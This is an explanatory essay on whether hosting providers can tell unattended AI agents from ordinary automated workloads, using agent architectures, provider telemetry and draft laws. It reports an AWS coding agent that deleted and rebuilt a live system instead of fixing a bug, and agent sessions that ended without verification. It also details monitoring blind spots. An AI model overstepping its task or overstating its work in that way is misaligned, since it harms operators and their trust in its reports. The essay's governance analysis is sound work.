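# Telling unattended AI agents from ordinary automated cloud workloads

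## Automated jobs, AI agents and what a hosting provider can see

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model to choose actions, such as running a command or editing a file, which other programs then carry out. An agent runs unattended when no person approves or watches its actions as they happen. Many agents run on machines in data centres that customers rent from a company called a hosting provider. A workload is the program or set of programs a customer runs on those machines.

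People who worry about what unattended AI agents might do have looked to hosting providers for help, since a provider has a record of who the customer is and can switch the machine off. Any legal duty on providers would need a definition of "unattended AI agent" that a company can apply to real workloads. Whether anyone can write one is an open question. It is harder than it looks because nearly all ordinary workloads in a data centre also run unattended.

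### Programs that run with nobody present

An online shop that rents its computers might run five kinds of automated job. At two every morning, a timer starts a script that backs up the order database. Programmers call this a cron job, after the Unix scheduler. When a programmer submits a change to the shop's code in the afternoon, it starts a build pipeline (often called CI, for continuous integration). A server fetches the code, compiles it, runs several hundred tests and, if they pass, puts the new version online, whether or not the programmer is watching. A bot, meaning a program that uses a service much as a person would, visits three competitors' websites every ten minutes and records their prices. On the last day of the month, a batch process works through the accumulated orders and produces 40,000 invoices. An autoscaler tracks the load on the shop's servers, rents two more machines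 when the load passes a threshold and returns them when it falls. It is considered normal for the autoscaler to spend the company's money and rebuild part of its infrastructure without anyone's approval.

Cloud computing normally runs unattended, and the US government's standard definition of the cloud offers some support for this. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists as an essential feature that customers can obtain computing power "automatically without requiring human interaction with each service provider". It adds that capacity can grow and shrink with demand, in some cases automatically. Both passages describe how customers rent machines and do not specify what runs on them.

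The best counts of the programs themselves come from serverless functions, which are short programs that the provider starts when a trigger fires. *Serverless in the Wild* (2020) reports that 29% of applications on Microsoft's Azure had at least one timer trigger. Timers started 15.6% of all functions but only 2% of runs, because most timers fired at most once a minute. Four applications contained more than a thousand functions each. These four and three others had machine-generated function names, which suggested large automated testing. *Serverless Cold Starts and Where to Find Them* (2024) reports that timers made up 42% of triggers on Huawei's cloud, and that the activity of timed functions hardly changed during a holiday period. The Azure and Huawei figures come from different platforms, so they do not show a trend.

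*A Review of Serverless Use Cases and their Characteristics* (2020) reports manual triggers in 9% of its use cases and web requests in 46%. A web request may come from a shopper's click or from another program, so the share of runs that a person starts, directly or indirectly, is probably well above 9%, but the provider cannot determine that share from the trigger type.

A platform's daily rhythm gives some indication of whether people are driving its traffic. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (Akbari, Lazreg and colleagues, 2026) compared eight public records of serverless platforms. On IBM's, the volume of requests fell by 68.8% from the daily peak to the overnight low, as one would expect if people drove it. In the 2019 Azure record, the fall was only 16.1%, and weekends made a difference of 2.3%. Akbari and colleagues attributed this steadiness to customers spread across the globe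 or to background work. On Globus, a platform for scientific computing, about a quarter of all calls arrived sixty seconds after the previous one, a pattern typical of jobs on a one-minute timer, and sudden batch submissions pushed traffic to as much as 310 times its average. Activity at night, regular timing and sudden bursts are therefore ordinary on these platforms, even though they look machine-like.

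### One pass through an agent loop

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on a programmer's own machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the example of a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the software.

An ordinary program called the agent loop, or "harness", starts the work. It gathers the context: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. It sends this context to a model API, a network service that takes a prompt and returns a model's output. The output is either a message for the user, which ends the work, or a request to run a tool. In Bolin's example, the output is a request to run the tool named "shell" with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents. The loop runs the command on the local machine, appends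 the printed text to the context, and sends everything to the model API again. The model's next output can then be a command that edits the file, since the file's contents are now in the context.

The loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request. Bolin notes that this can take hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the full history on every pass so that the API server does not have to store it. The total data sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. When the history gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter one.

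The model outputs text, and an ordinary program turns that text into a command that reads the file. Someone watching only the machine would see `cat README.md` run exactly as it might in a backup script. The command itself doesn't show whether it belongs to a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance, as in the script, or depends on what the model just returned, as in the agent.

An agent can also start in the same way as any other job. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has its own cron scheduler, which wakes the agent at a set time. OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* says that the scheduler runs inside the Gateway, one of OpenClaw's own processes, and "not inside the model". The scheduler in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, runs both agent jobs and jobs marked "no_agent", which call no language model, so nobody could tell the two kinds apart by looking at the timer.

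### Model, loop and tools on separate machines

In the simplest arrangement, the loop and its tools run in the same place, and only the model runs elsewhere. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this as a common choice, with the loop running in the same container (an isolated compartment on a shared machine) as the files it works on.

The parts don't have to run in the same place, though. Users can change the address to which Codex sends its prompts. Its tools can come from Codex itself, from the model API, which may offer web search, or from outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. So a customer can run the loop on one company's virtual machine, buy the model's output from a second company, and use tools run by a third.

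Anthropic sells a service, Managed Agents, that reverses this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the loop and the model run on Anthropic's machines, while the commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for executing code. The sandbox can belong to the customer or to a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. Some of the tools may run on separate servers inside the customer's private network.

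Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reduces the connection between the loop and the sandbox to a single form, in which the loop sends a tool's name and input and receives text. The loop creates a container only when the model's output calls for one, so a session that needs no sandbox leaves no trace with the sandbox company. When a session does need one, the company receives commands from outside and executes them, but the model's traffic never passes through its machines. A company that hosts only the loop sees plenty of traffic to a model API and perhaps no commands.

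Agents vary in how they reach the model, too. Canale and Soulis (2026), who built a tool for finding agents on office computers, list the routes in *Detecting Shadow AI*. An agent can call the model's maker directly, or use the same model through a cloud company at the customer's own address. It can go through an aggregator, which resells many companies' models behind one address, or through a relay, a server that passes requests on to a model API under another name. It can also use a model on the same machine and send nothing out. Most agents let the user switch routes by changing one setting.

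### What the provider can observe

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews with cloud providers and the companies' privacy policies to work out what information providers hold. They studied the training and running of very large models, but their list of that information also applies to agents.

Account and billing data are the least intrusive. The provider has the customer's name, address and payment card, the internet addresses they log in from, the type of machine they rent and the hours they use it. Heim and colleagues found that customers can falsify much of the personal information but can hardly alter the record of hardware and hours. That record is little help in spotting an agent, because a small machine rented by the month costs the same whether it runs the shop's price-checking bot or an agent.

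The provider also keeps logs of calls to its management interface, the service through which customers create machines, open storage and change permissions. These logs record an autoscaler's calls, and would also record those of an agent that rents machines. They don't cover a program that only runs commands inside a machine it already has.

A hosting provider can also see network metadata, including which addresses a machine contacted, when, how much data passed, and which domain names it looked up. Encryption hides the contents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers its customers a security service, GuardDuty, that analyzes management logs, network flow records and domain-name queries. According to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, the analysis begins as soon as a customer turns on the service, and the customer doesn't need to enable anything else. This implies that AWS can produce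 these records for an account without the customer's help, but it does not show whether AWS may read them for its own purposes.

Opinions differ on how much metadata would reveal. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that escape human control. In *Signals in the Noise*, the researchers regard traffic to model services as the most reliable structural detection point now available, because a small number of cloud companies carry most of the advanced models' work. They also say that their frameworks have not been tested in a real incident. Canale and Soulis are more doubtful, because the network does not reveal which program opened a connection and an aggregator or relay may have an innocuous name. They write about office laptops, but a provider that looks at a rented machine from outside has the same blind spots.

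Hardware telemetry, meaning automatically collected measurements such as processor load, memory traffic and power draw, can reveal more about what a customer is running. Providers already gather some of these measurements to keep their equipment healthy, and Heim and colleagues think they could show whether a customer is training a large model. Customers could disguise the pattern, but doing so would probably slow their work. When an agent calls a model hosted elsewhere, the heavy computation happens in someone else's data center, so the provider's measurements don't capture it.

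The last place to look is inside the guest, meaning the customer's operating system and programs within a rented virtual machine. The guest contains the running processes, code and files, and, if the agent loop runs there, the prompts and tool requests. These offer the most direct evidence of an agent loop, but providers do not normally look at them. According to Heim and colleagues, providers typically cannot, by design, retain or inspect customers' code and data. Customers can choose to allow it, and AWS's *What is Amazon GuardDuty?* lists monitoring of running programs and scanning of disk volumes among the options they may switch on. Since the technical means exist for customers who want them, a dispute over requiring providers to inspect every guest would mostly be about permission.

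Even a company that runs the whole system may avoid looking inside it. An early version of Anthropic's Managed Agents kept everything in one container, and when a session got stuck, an engineer could find the cause only by opening a shell inside that container. Because the container often held users' data, Anthropic's engineers concluded that they essentially could not debug stuck sessions.

### How the service model changes the view

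What the provider can see depends on what the customer has rented. In Mell and Grance's scheme, a customer who rents a plain virtual machine controls the operating system, storage and applications, while the provider controls the underlying infrastructure. The shop's nightly backup timer runs inside the virtual machine, so the provider may notice that the machine gets busy at two in the morning but has no record of a schedule.

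With functions or managed containers, the provider also runs the operating system and starts the program itself, so it learns much more. The records that Akbari and colleagues compared include, depending on the platform, the trigger, programming language, running time, and memory and processor use. The Globus record also lists the software libraries that each function imports and includes measures of its source code. A provider with that kind of record could notice a library for calling language models, but it would still have to find out whether the program calls the model once, for example to summarise a document, or calls it in a loop.

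In practice, some containers run much like virtual machines. On IBM's platform, at least half of the workloads kept one copy running at all times, and some containers lasted the full nine and a half weeks of the record. A program that runs for weeks in a container the customer built can manage its own timers and loop, so the provider can learn little more from its log of triggers than it could with a virtual machine.

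The company that operates a managed agent product knows it is running agents because it sells them as agents. It runs the loop and, in Anthropic's design, keeps a session log, a running record of everything that happened, outside both the loop and the sandbox. The company that supplies the sandbox has no such log. A legal duty on "hosting providers" would apply to both companies, and a customer who disliked the duty could move the loop from the managed product, where it is most visible, to a bare virtual machine, where it is least visible.

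### The 2024 proposal for compute providers

The idea of giving hosting companies a role in this goes back at least to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), in which Chan, Ezell and colleagues were concerned that an agent working without human supervision can take many consequential actions before anyone notices. In a later example, Bollinger and colleagues report that a coding agent at AWS was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

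Chan and colleagues wanted governments and others to have "visibility", which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They examined agent identifiers (labels that tie an action to an agent and to someone responsible for it), real-time monitoring and activity logs. Companies that serve models or agents to users would do most of this work, since they already handle the inputs and outputs. But this arrangement doesn't cover users who download a model and run it on rented hardware, or who assemble an agent from several companies' parts. For these cases, Chan and colleagues propose a role for the compute provider, the company that supplies the hardware. If the provider can identify large deployments and "whether they correspond to agent activities", it could ask the customer for proof that visibility measures are in place.

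The proposal depends on both conditions in that "if". The first, size, is easier to check, because a customer who runs a large model on rented hardware needs many specialised chips for many hours, and that usage appears on the bill. Existing tools help much less with the second condition, that the activity be an agent's. Heim and colleagues sort AI workloads by stage of a model's life (design, training, refinement and deployment), so an agent and a translation service built on the same model both count as deployment. When the model runs at another company, size stops helping too, because a thousand agent loops that mostly wait for replies can fit on modest machines that wouldn't stand out.

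Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that not all non-human activity comes from AI agents, giving automated trading and advertising auctions as examples, but they leave open how a provider would tell the difference. They also warn that because a handful of companies dominate the market, monitoring those companies' customers would come close to monitoring much of society. They call for further study and voluntary standards before any mandate. A provider that cannot tell an agent from a scheduler has two ways to comply with such a request. It can demand proof of agent safeguards from every customer with many cron jobs, or it can ask only the customers who have already said that they run agents.

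## Defining an agent so that ordinary automation falls outside

A definition that works for hosting providers has to distinguish between programs that do the same work at the same hour on the same kind of machine. Suppose the online shop runs its test suite every night at two. Some tests fail, and the shop wants the failures dealt with before its programmers arrive. It could set up the job in four ways.

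Job A is a script with fixed rules. If a test failed because of a library's new version, the script restores the old version, and if a test timed out, it runs the test again. It then pushes any change, which means sending it to the repository where the shop keeps its code. Job B is the same script with one call to a language model at the end. The model summarizes the remaining failures, and the script emails the summary to the programmers. Job C is an agent. A loop calls a language model, and the model's output determines which files to open, what to edit and when to rerun the tests through a shell (a program that executes typed commands). The agent then pushes the fix. Job D works like Job C, except that a programmer must approve each push.

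A definition of "AI agent" should include C and D and exclude A and B. Whether D is also unattended depends on what the programmer's approval involves.

Three more jobs are harder to classify. Job E is the same as job C, except that a build pipeline starts it as one step among thirty ordinary ones. Job F follows a fixed sequence of steps, most of which are model calls. One call classifies the failure, another writes a patch (a small change to the code), and the script applies the patch, reruns the tests and pushes the result if they pass. Job G is an autoscaler that learned by trial and error when to rent machines. It uses no language model.

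Five simple tests recur in laws and papers on the subject, usually in combination. Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its environment, such as a shell or a browser. The table applies the five tests and this three-part definition to the seven jobs.

| Job | No person present | Uses a language model | Model chooses the next step | Actions not fixed in advance | Tools that change the world | Three-part definition |
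|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed rules | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| B: fixed rules, one model call | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| C: model in a loop with a shell | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D: as C, a person approves pushes | until the push | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E: as C, started by a pipeline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F: fixed path of model calls | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | unclear |
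| G: learned autoscaler | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

### Absence of a person, presence of a model

The absence of a person does not help identify agents, since every job in the table except D runs from start to finish without one. US law has nevertheless used such a definition since 2000, when the E-SIGN Act, the federal law on electronic signatures, defined an "electronic agent" as an automated means that acts "in whole or in part without review or action by an individual". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) considers this broad enough to cover modern AI agents. It also covers job A and the shop's monthly invoices, and the words "in part" bring in job D, which edits and tests without review. This breadth does little harm in a statute meant to keep contracts valid when a program helped to form them, but a statute that used the same definition to require providers to monitor or report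 agents would cover most cloud workloads.

Defining an agent as any program that uses a language model excludes job A but includes job B. In *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of eleven regulatory and policy frameworks, Osmond and Jego (2026) object to definitions based on the model. They argue that a very large model that only produces text has no agency, while a smaller, older one running in a loop with permission to write to a database has a good deal. They are criticizing the G7's category of "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", but the objection also applies to job B, where even the best model on the market would only write the text of an email.

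The test also excludes job G, a learned autoscaler, which may or may not be a mistake. Job G acts with nobody watching, but so do ordinary autoscalers, which providers have accepted for years.

### Who chooses the next step

In job B, a programmer set the order of the steps in advance. In job C, the model's latest output determines whether the program opens another file, reruns a test or stops. Osmond and Jego consider this the whole difference. They describe agency as a change of structure, from a single pass through a model to a repeated loop with tools, and reject the common idea that autonomy comes in levels.

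A structural test gives a clear yes or no for jobs B and C, but cases between them are harder. Suppose the shop changes job B so that the model's output also includes one word, "retry" or "ignore", and the script acts on it. The model now makes one choice between two steps, and I doubt many programmers would call the result an agent. If the shop adds the word "patch", returns each result to the model and allows five rounds, most of them probably would. Osmond and Jego's definition, assembled from six developers' documentation, has the same difficulty because it requires a system to act "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", and "minimal" is a matter of degree.

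In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) treat autonomy as a matter of degree and try to grade it by reading source code. Three researchers scored each of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. For actions, the lowest grade meant that the application could only converse, the middle grade that it could use tools configured in advance, and the highest that it could execute arbitrary code. For orchestration, the lowest grade meant that interactions followed a predetermined order, the middle grade that their order was flexible but limited, and the highest that they had no set end.

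Eight of the ten applications could execute arbitrary code, but only three had no set end to their interactions. One of them, Composio, received the highest grade for actions and the lowest for orchestration. A program can therefore have great freedom in what it does but little in the order it does it, so a statute that tested only the first would classify some real products differently from one that tested only the second.

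Agreement among the three scorers, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.67 for orchestration and only 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can write their own tools or add other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell what a program can do. The disagreement may be smaller than 0.30 suggests, because kappa tends to fall when nearly all cases land in one category, as they did here. Still, the scorers were specialists with the complete source code, which a hosting provider normally doesn't have.

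### Fixed lists of actions and tools that change things

A criterion based on whether the possible actions are fixed in advance has another weakness. If the shop in job C replaced the agent's shell with three tools, for editing a file, running the tests and pushing, the list of actions would be short and fixed. But a test is a program, so an agent that can edit a test and then run it can execute nearly anything the machine allows. Job F is marked "partly" in the table for a similar reason, because its path never changes but the script runs patch code that a model wrote.

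The test also fails in the other direction. A customer-service agent might only be able to answer a complaint, issue a refund, or pass the complaint to a person. Its list of actions is fixed, but a model chooses among them repeatedly without supervision and can give away a lot of money in a night. Meanwhile, an ordinary build pipeline runs whatever code programmers submit, which the pipeline's author could not have listed in advance.

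Tools that change things outside the program are even more common. Job A pushes code, the backup script writes to storage, and the autoscaler rents machines. On its own, this test covers almost every program a business runs. But it leaves out an agent that only searches and reads, which matters if the concern is leaks rather than damage. An agent that cannot delete the customer database may still send its contents to a model company in a prompt.

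### Where the three-part definition puts the weight

Canale and Soulis wanted a definition that would cover both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines, so they avoided mentioning products. The definition classifies all four nightly jobs correctly, though job B is a close case. Its script reaches a model and has a shell, which it uses to run the tests, so it meets two of the three conditions and falls outside the definition only because it has no loop.

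A loop is a pattern in the order a program runs its instructions, and it has no installer or network address of its own. Canale and Soulis's detector for office computers uses a rule that a machine can check, but the rule is narrower than a sound definition. It tests whether a process communicates with a model and has a shell among the programs it started. Job B could match that rule. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the rule would miss an agent that edits files or makes web requests inside its own process, because such an agent starts no shell.

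Job F exposes a gap in the wording. Its script turns the model's output into actions by applying the patch, and with forty failures it does this forty times in a loop. Canale and Soulis add in their description of agents that the results go back to the model, but job F could easily meet that requirement by passing its test results to a model for a closing report. The model would still have no influence on what happens next. A tighter loop condition would require the program to carry out an action selected by the model's output, return the result to the model, and let the next output select another action or stop. Jobs C, D and E meet this condition, as does the customer-service agent with three options, but jobs B and F do not.

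The definition leaves out job F, even though F puts model-written code into the shop's repository with no person reading it. Anyone worried about unreviewed code has nearly as much reason to worry about F as about C. But if the patch doesn't work, job F stops or moves on to the next test, whereas the agent in job C can keep trying other things, including changes to parts of the system that nobody had in mind when they wrote the instructions. Whether that difference justifies a separate legal category depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent.

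Job E meets the definition, but it is unclear how much of the workload should count as the agent. The agent may run for only ten minutes of an hour-long pipeline. Counting the whole pipeline would make twenty-nine ordinary steps part of an agent because of one other step. Counting only that step would require someone to look inside the pipeline to find it. Canale and Soulis observe that a running agent is often a tree of processes, with a main program at the top and tool servers, shells and browsers below it. This suggests a workable boundary that includes the program running the loop and everything it starts, but excludes the pipeline above it.

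Only the words "language model" exclude job G, the learned autoscaler, from the definition. The autoscaler chooses its own next step, observes the result and chooses again, which is the structure that Osmond and Jego regard as decisive. If a drafter replaced "language model" with "AI model" to keep up with technical change, the definition would include it. The drafter would then have to settle what counts as AI, a question on which European regulators have spent some effort.

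### How EU law separates AI from ordinary software

The EU's AI Act applies to an "AI system", which Article 3(1) describes as a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" able to influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. For example, all software runs on a machine, and adaptiveness, the ability to keep learning in use, is optional.

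Even the autonomy requirement is easy to meet. The Commission requires some independence from human involvement, and a system that needs a person to type every input qualifies if it then produces the output by itself. The requirement therefore doesn't distinguish job C from job D. Under the guidelines, a recommendation that a person would have evaluated becomes a decision once the system applies it automatically, and this distinction fits the two jobs. But the Act lists both recommendations and decisions as outputs of an AI system, so the definition doesn't depend on which one a program produces.

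The most important part of the definition is inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) excludes software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The guidelines also exclude basic data processing, such as a database query that finds last month's customers; classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves with a hand-written scoring rule; and very simple prediction, such as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The shop's backups and invoices clearly belong with these examples, and at first sight job A does too.

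The line is less firm than the examples suggest. The Commission counts expert systems as AI, including early medical programs that drew conclusions from rules written by doctors. If the shop's programmers expanded job A to several hundred rules linking symptoms to faults, it would begin to resemble one of those programs. The guidelines set no number of rules at which a script becomes an expert system.

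Job G is even harder to classify, and a lawyer could argue either side. The Commission lists reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which the autoscaler learned, as an AI technique and gives a robot arm as the example. But the guidelines exclude a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, partly because it performs about as well as established methods. An autoscaler that predicts load and allocates machines does much the same thing.

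The Irish Council for Civil Liberties finds a similar problem with how the guidelines treat logistic regression, a standard statistical method they mention among the exclusions. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the council argues that the method falls within the Act when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public benefits, and that the guidelines conflict with the recital they are meant to explain.

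The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, says that no exhaustive list is possible, and notes that its guidelines are not binding. This uncertainty is tolerable in the AI Act because the definition alone imposes almost no obligations, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. But a hosting provider with a duty towards every agent on its machines would have to decide quickly whether each workload was an agent.

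The EU line is also in the wrong place for a duty concerned with agents. It falls between jobs A and B, because B contains a language model that generates content, but such a duty needs a line between B and C.

### Official definitions of an agent in 2026

The EU has not drawn that second line. In its official guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that EU law does not define "AI agent" and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient to cover agents. It reports broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, receives and processes input from its environment and acts on it. Job A meets this minimum every time it reads a test result and restores a library, so it is excluded only because an agent must also be an AI system.

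A California bill, SB 1106, came closer to excluding ordinary automation. Introduced by state senator Christopher Cabaldon, it would have put "agentic artificial intelligence" into state law. It would mainly have added agents to a state risk analysis and to an inventory of systems that state agencies use, and it would have created no duties for hosting providers. Under the June 2026 version, an agent had to be "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output involves chance. It also had to be capable of pursuing multistep objectives by breaking them down, executing actions, and "egressing the network or shell".

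*SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, called this version "neither simple nor broad". It cites objections from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The group feared that companies could avoid the definition by using systems that don't rely on chance, and that enforcement agencies would have to prove how much a product relies on it. The group also pointed out that a system that could carry out tasks and use outside services would fall outside the definition if it lacked the network capability.

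The group's own wording is too narrow, because it requires "multiple coordinated AI agents" and so would exclude job C, a single agent working alone. The requirement reflects a split in vocabulary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concluded in February 2026 that "AI agent" generally refers to a single system that acts with tools towards a goal, while "agentic AI" usually refers to several such systems working together. Osmond and Jego criticise the EU's data protection supervisor for reserving "agentic AI" for multiple systems, since one model with tools already poses the risks at issue. The committee floated a version that allowed for "one or more agents", but both that version and the advocacy group's define agentic AI using the word "agent" without defining "agent" itself.

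The July version dropped "stochastic". It covers an AI system that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by independently breaking them into tasks, adjusts its behaviour to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and can act in the world, for example by executing code. The list of example actions ends mid-phrase, with "operating outside its own". The definition excludes a system that only responds to direct prompts and has neither a shell nor network access, but few workloads on a rented machine lack both. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so the definition did not become law.

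In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, policy guidance that China's government issued in May 2026 defines agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks autonomously. The guidance sets no threshold for any of these abilities. Job C has memory in the sense that the night's history stays in the context sent to the model, but it is unclear whether that is enough to meet the definition.

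The table shows how each of these definitions applies to the same seven jobs. The California and Chinese columns are interpretations of the text, since no court has applied either definition.

| Job | US E-SIGN Act (2000) | EU "AI system" | California SB 1106, July version | China, 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed rules | yes | no, unless an expert system | no | probably not |
| B: fixed rules, one model call | yes | yes | no | probably not |
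| C: model in a loop with a shell | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D: as C, a person approves pushes | yes | yes | probably | probably |
| E: as C, started by a pipeline | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F: fixed path of model calls | yes | yes | probably not | unclear |
| G: learned autoscaler | yes | arguable | unclear | unclear |

California's July wording best separates agents from ordinary automation. Under it, Job D only probably counts as an agent, because its push waits for consent, though every earlier step runs without it. Job F does not count, because a programmer, rather than the system, broke the goal into tasks.

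*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a US Senate discussion draft, avoids having to separate AI agents from ordinary automation by defining an agent through permission. It uses the term "custodial user agent" for a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The draft defines artificial intelligence but doesn't require an agent to use it, so a fixed script that a user authorises to manage their account would qualify as readily as a language model in a loop. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that the bill has since been introduced as S. 5051 and is aimed at agents for shopping and similar consumer tasks. The definition is sensible for that purpose, because a platform can ask for proof of permission. The nightly jobs mostly fall outside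 it, since they work on the shop's own code.

The California committee argued that a durable definition should describe what a system does rather than how it does it, and that businesses shouldn't have to work through technical design questions to learn whether a law covers them. Osmond and Jego instead want a definition based on the loop, the tools and the permissions. The nightly jobs support their view on substance. Jobs A and C can do exactly the same thing on a given night, restoring the same library and pushing the same change, so a definition based on what they do that night couldn't separate them. But the committee's practical point still holds, because the company renting out the machine may have no way to find out that job C contains a loop, even though the customer who wrote it knows.

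### One agent on two companies' machines

All of these definitions treat the agent as a single thing, which a provider could presumably host. Split arrangements such as Anthropic's Managed Agents don't fit this assumption. Cursor, which makes coding agents, introduced another such arrangement in September 2026. Pertschuk explains in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* that the agent loop, the planning and the model calls stay in Cursor's cloud, while a machine the customer manages holds the code, edits the files and runs the commands.

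The customer installs Cursor's command-line program and starts a "worker" on a machine. The worker opens a long-lived encrypted connection to Cursor, which never initiates a connection into the customer's network. Cursor's agent loop sends each tool call over this connection, and the worker returns the result. The machine can be a laptop, a single virtual machine, or one of a pool that grows as requests arrive and shrinks afterwards. It can also be a small virtual machine that runs on Amazon's Lambda service in the customer's own AWS account, starts from a saved snapshot, and suspends when idle.

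Suppose the shop runs job C this way. The machine at AWS has the tools but no loop, and it doesn't need to contact a model. Cursor has the loop, and the model may run on Cursor's machines or on someone else's. If "hosting an agent" means hosting all three parts of the definition, no single party hosts this agent, although it edits the shop's code every night. Canale and Soulis avoided a related problem by leaving cloud agents out of their study, on the grounds that those agents leave no footprint on the laptop. Cursor's arrangement does leave a footprint on the customer's machine, but it is that of a program that runs commands sent from elsewhere, as many ordinary build servers do.

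A drafter could define an agent's host as whoever hosts its loop, since the loop distinguishes C from A and stopping it stops the agent everywhere. In Cursor's case, this would put the responsibility on Cursor, which knows it is running agents, or on whichever provider rents machines to it. But if a customer runs the loop on a laptop at home and sends its commands to a hundred rented machines, no hosting provider hosts the loop.

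The alternative is to look to the host of the tools, where the files change and the damage would occur. AWS could stop the commands there by suspending the shop's machine, but this would not end the loop at Cursor, which might continue on another worker if the shop had a pool. AWS knows that customers can use Lambda this way, since one of its product managers recommends it in Cursor's announcement, but that doesn't mean it knows which customers' machines are doing so.

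Existing legal roles don't settle the matter either. The AI Act assigns duties to the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it, but Osmond and Jego argue that even this division breaks down when a customer wraps someone else's model in a loop and connects it to a live database. Neither role is defined by where a part runs. A definition could cover the loop, the model and the tools together wherever they run, but the law would still have to specify which part's host must act. In Cursor's arrangement, the host that can see the loop is a different company from the host that can switch off the shop's machine.

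## Defining "unattended"

Job D is the same as job C, except that a programmer must approve each push. Whether this makes job D "attended" depends on which kinds of human involvement count. A person can start a run, approve its actions before they take effect, watch it work, review the results afterwards, or only be able to stop it.

Two of these meanings don't separate the jobs. A timer starts both at two in the morning, so if the test were whether a person started the run, nearly every nightly job would be unattended. Anyone with the password to the shop's cloud account can stop either job, or the backups and the invoices, by switching off the machine, so almost no job would be unattended if the test were whether a person could stop it.

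Review afterwards is a weak form of attendance. If the programmers read the night's changes when they arrive, job C's changes have already been in the repository for hours. The checking may also be limited. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) estimates that 23.4% of code-editing episodes in 45 real coding-agent sessions ended with no independent verification after the last edit, with a wide margin of error (17% to 36%). A person who came back to one of those episodes had only the agent's statement that the work was finished.

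That leaves approving and watching, which both let a person step in while the work is going on. Researchers often arrange such roles on a scale. In one from Simmler and Frischknecht, reproduced by Cihon and colleagues, a person is "in the loop" if they approve each action, "on the loop" if they can veto it, "off the loop" if they hear about it afterwards, and "out of the loop" if the system acts independently. Job D occupies two places on this scale in one night. The programmer is off the loop for its edits and test runs, which nobody hears about until the request to push arrives, and in the loop for the push. A definition that uses the word "approval" therefore has to name the actions that need it.

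### One program, several degrees of supervision

Jobs C and D can be the same program with one setting changed. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user switches permission modes by pressing two keys, so an agent that asked before every command a minute ago may now ask before none. Such changes are likely in long sessions. In Khan and Kumar K S's sample, 42% of sessions spanned more than 24 hours, and people returned 195 times after more than half an hour away, so the same running program was presumably attended and unattended several times.

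The difference can also depend entirely on what a person does. If the shop's programmer approves every push without reading it, job D differs from job C only by a delay.

AutoGen, the framework behind the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored, has a setting called `human_input_mode` that controls when an agent asks a person for input. Under "always", the agent asks after every step. Under "terminate", it involves the person only in deciding when to end. Under "never", it doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. Even under "always", the agent may continue after a delay if no one answers, because a developer can give it an automatic reply.

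Besides actions and orchestration, Cihon and colleagues scored environment, observability and human involvement. The environment scale runs from a program with limits on internet access, memory and computing power, through one confined to a container, to one with access to both the internet and the machine it runs on. The observability scale runs from dashboards that explain the agent's work to users, through logs, to no logs. They based the human involvement score on the value of `human_input_mode`. "Always" received the lowest autonomy grade, "terminate" or a mixture the middle one, and "never" the highest.

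Seven of the ten applications received the highest grade, one the middle and two the lowest. Agreement among the scorers, again measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 across all five attributes, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment and 0.47 for observability. Agreement on human involvement was relatively high, as expected when the evidence is a named setting with three possible values.

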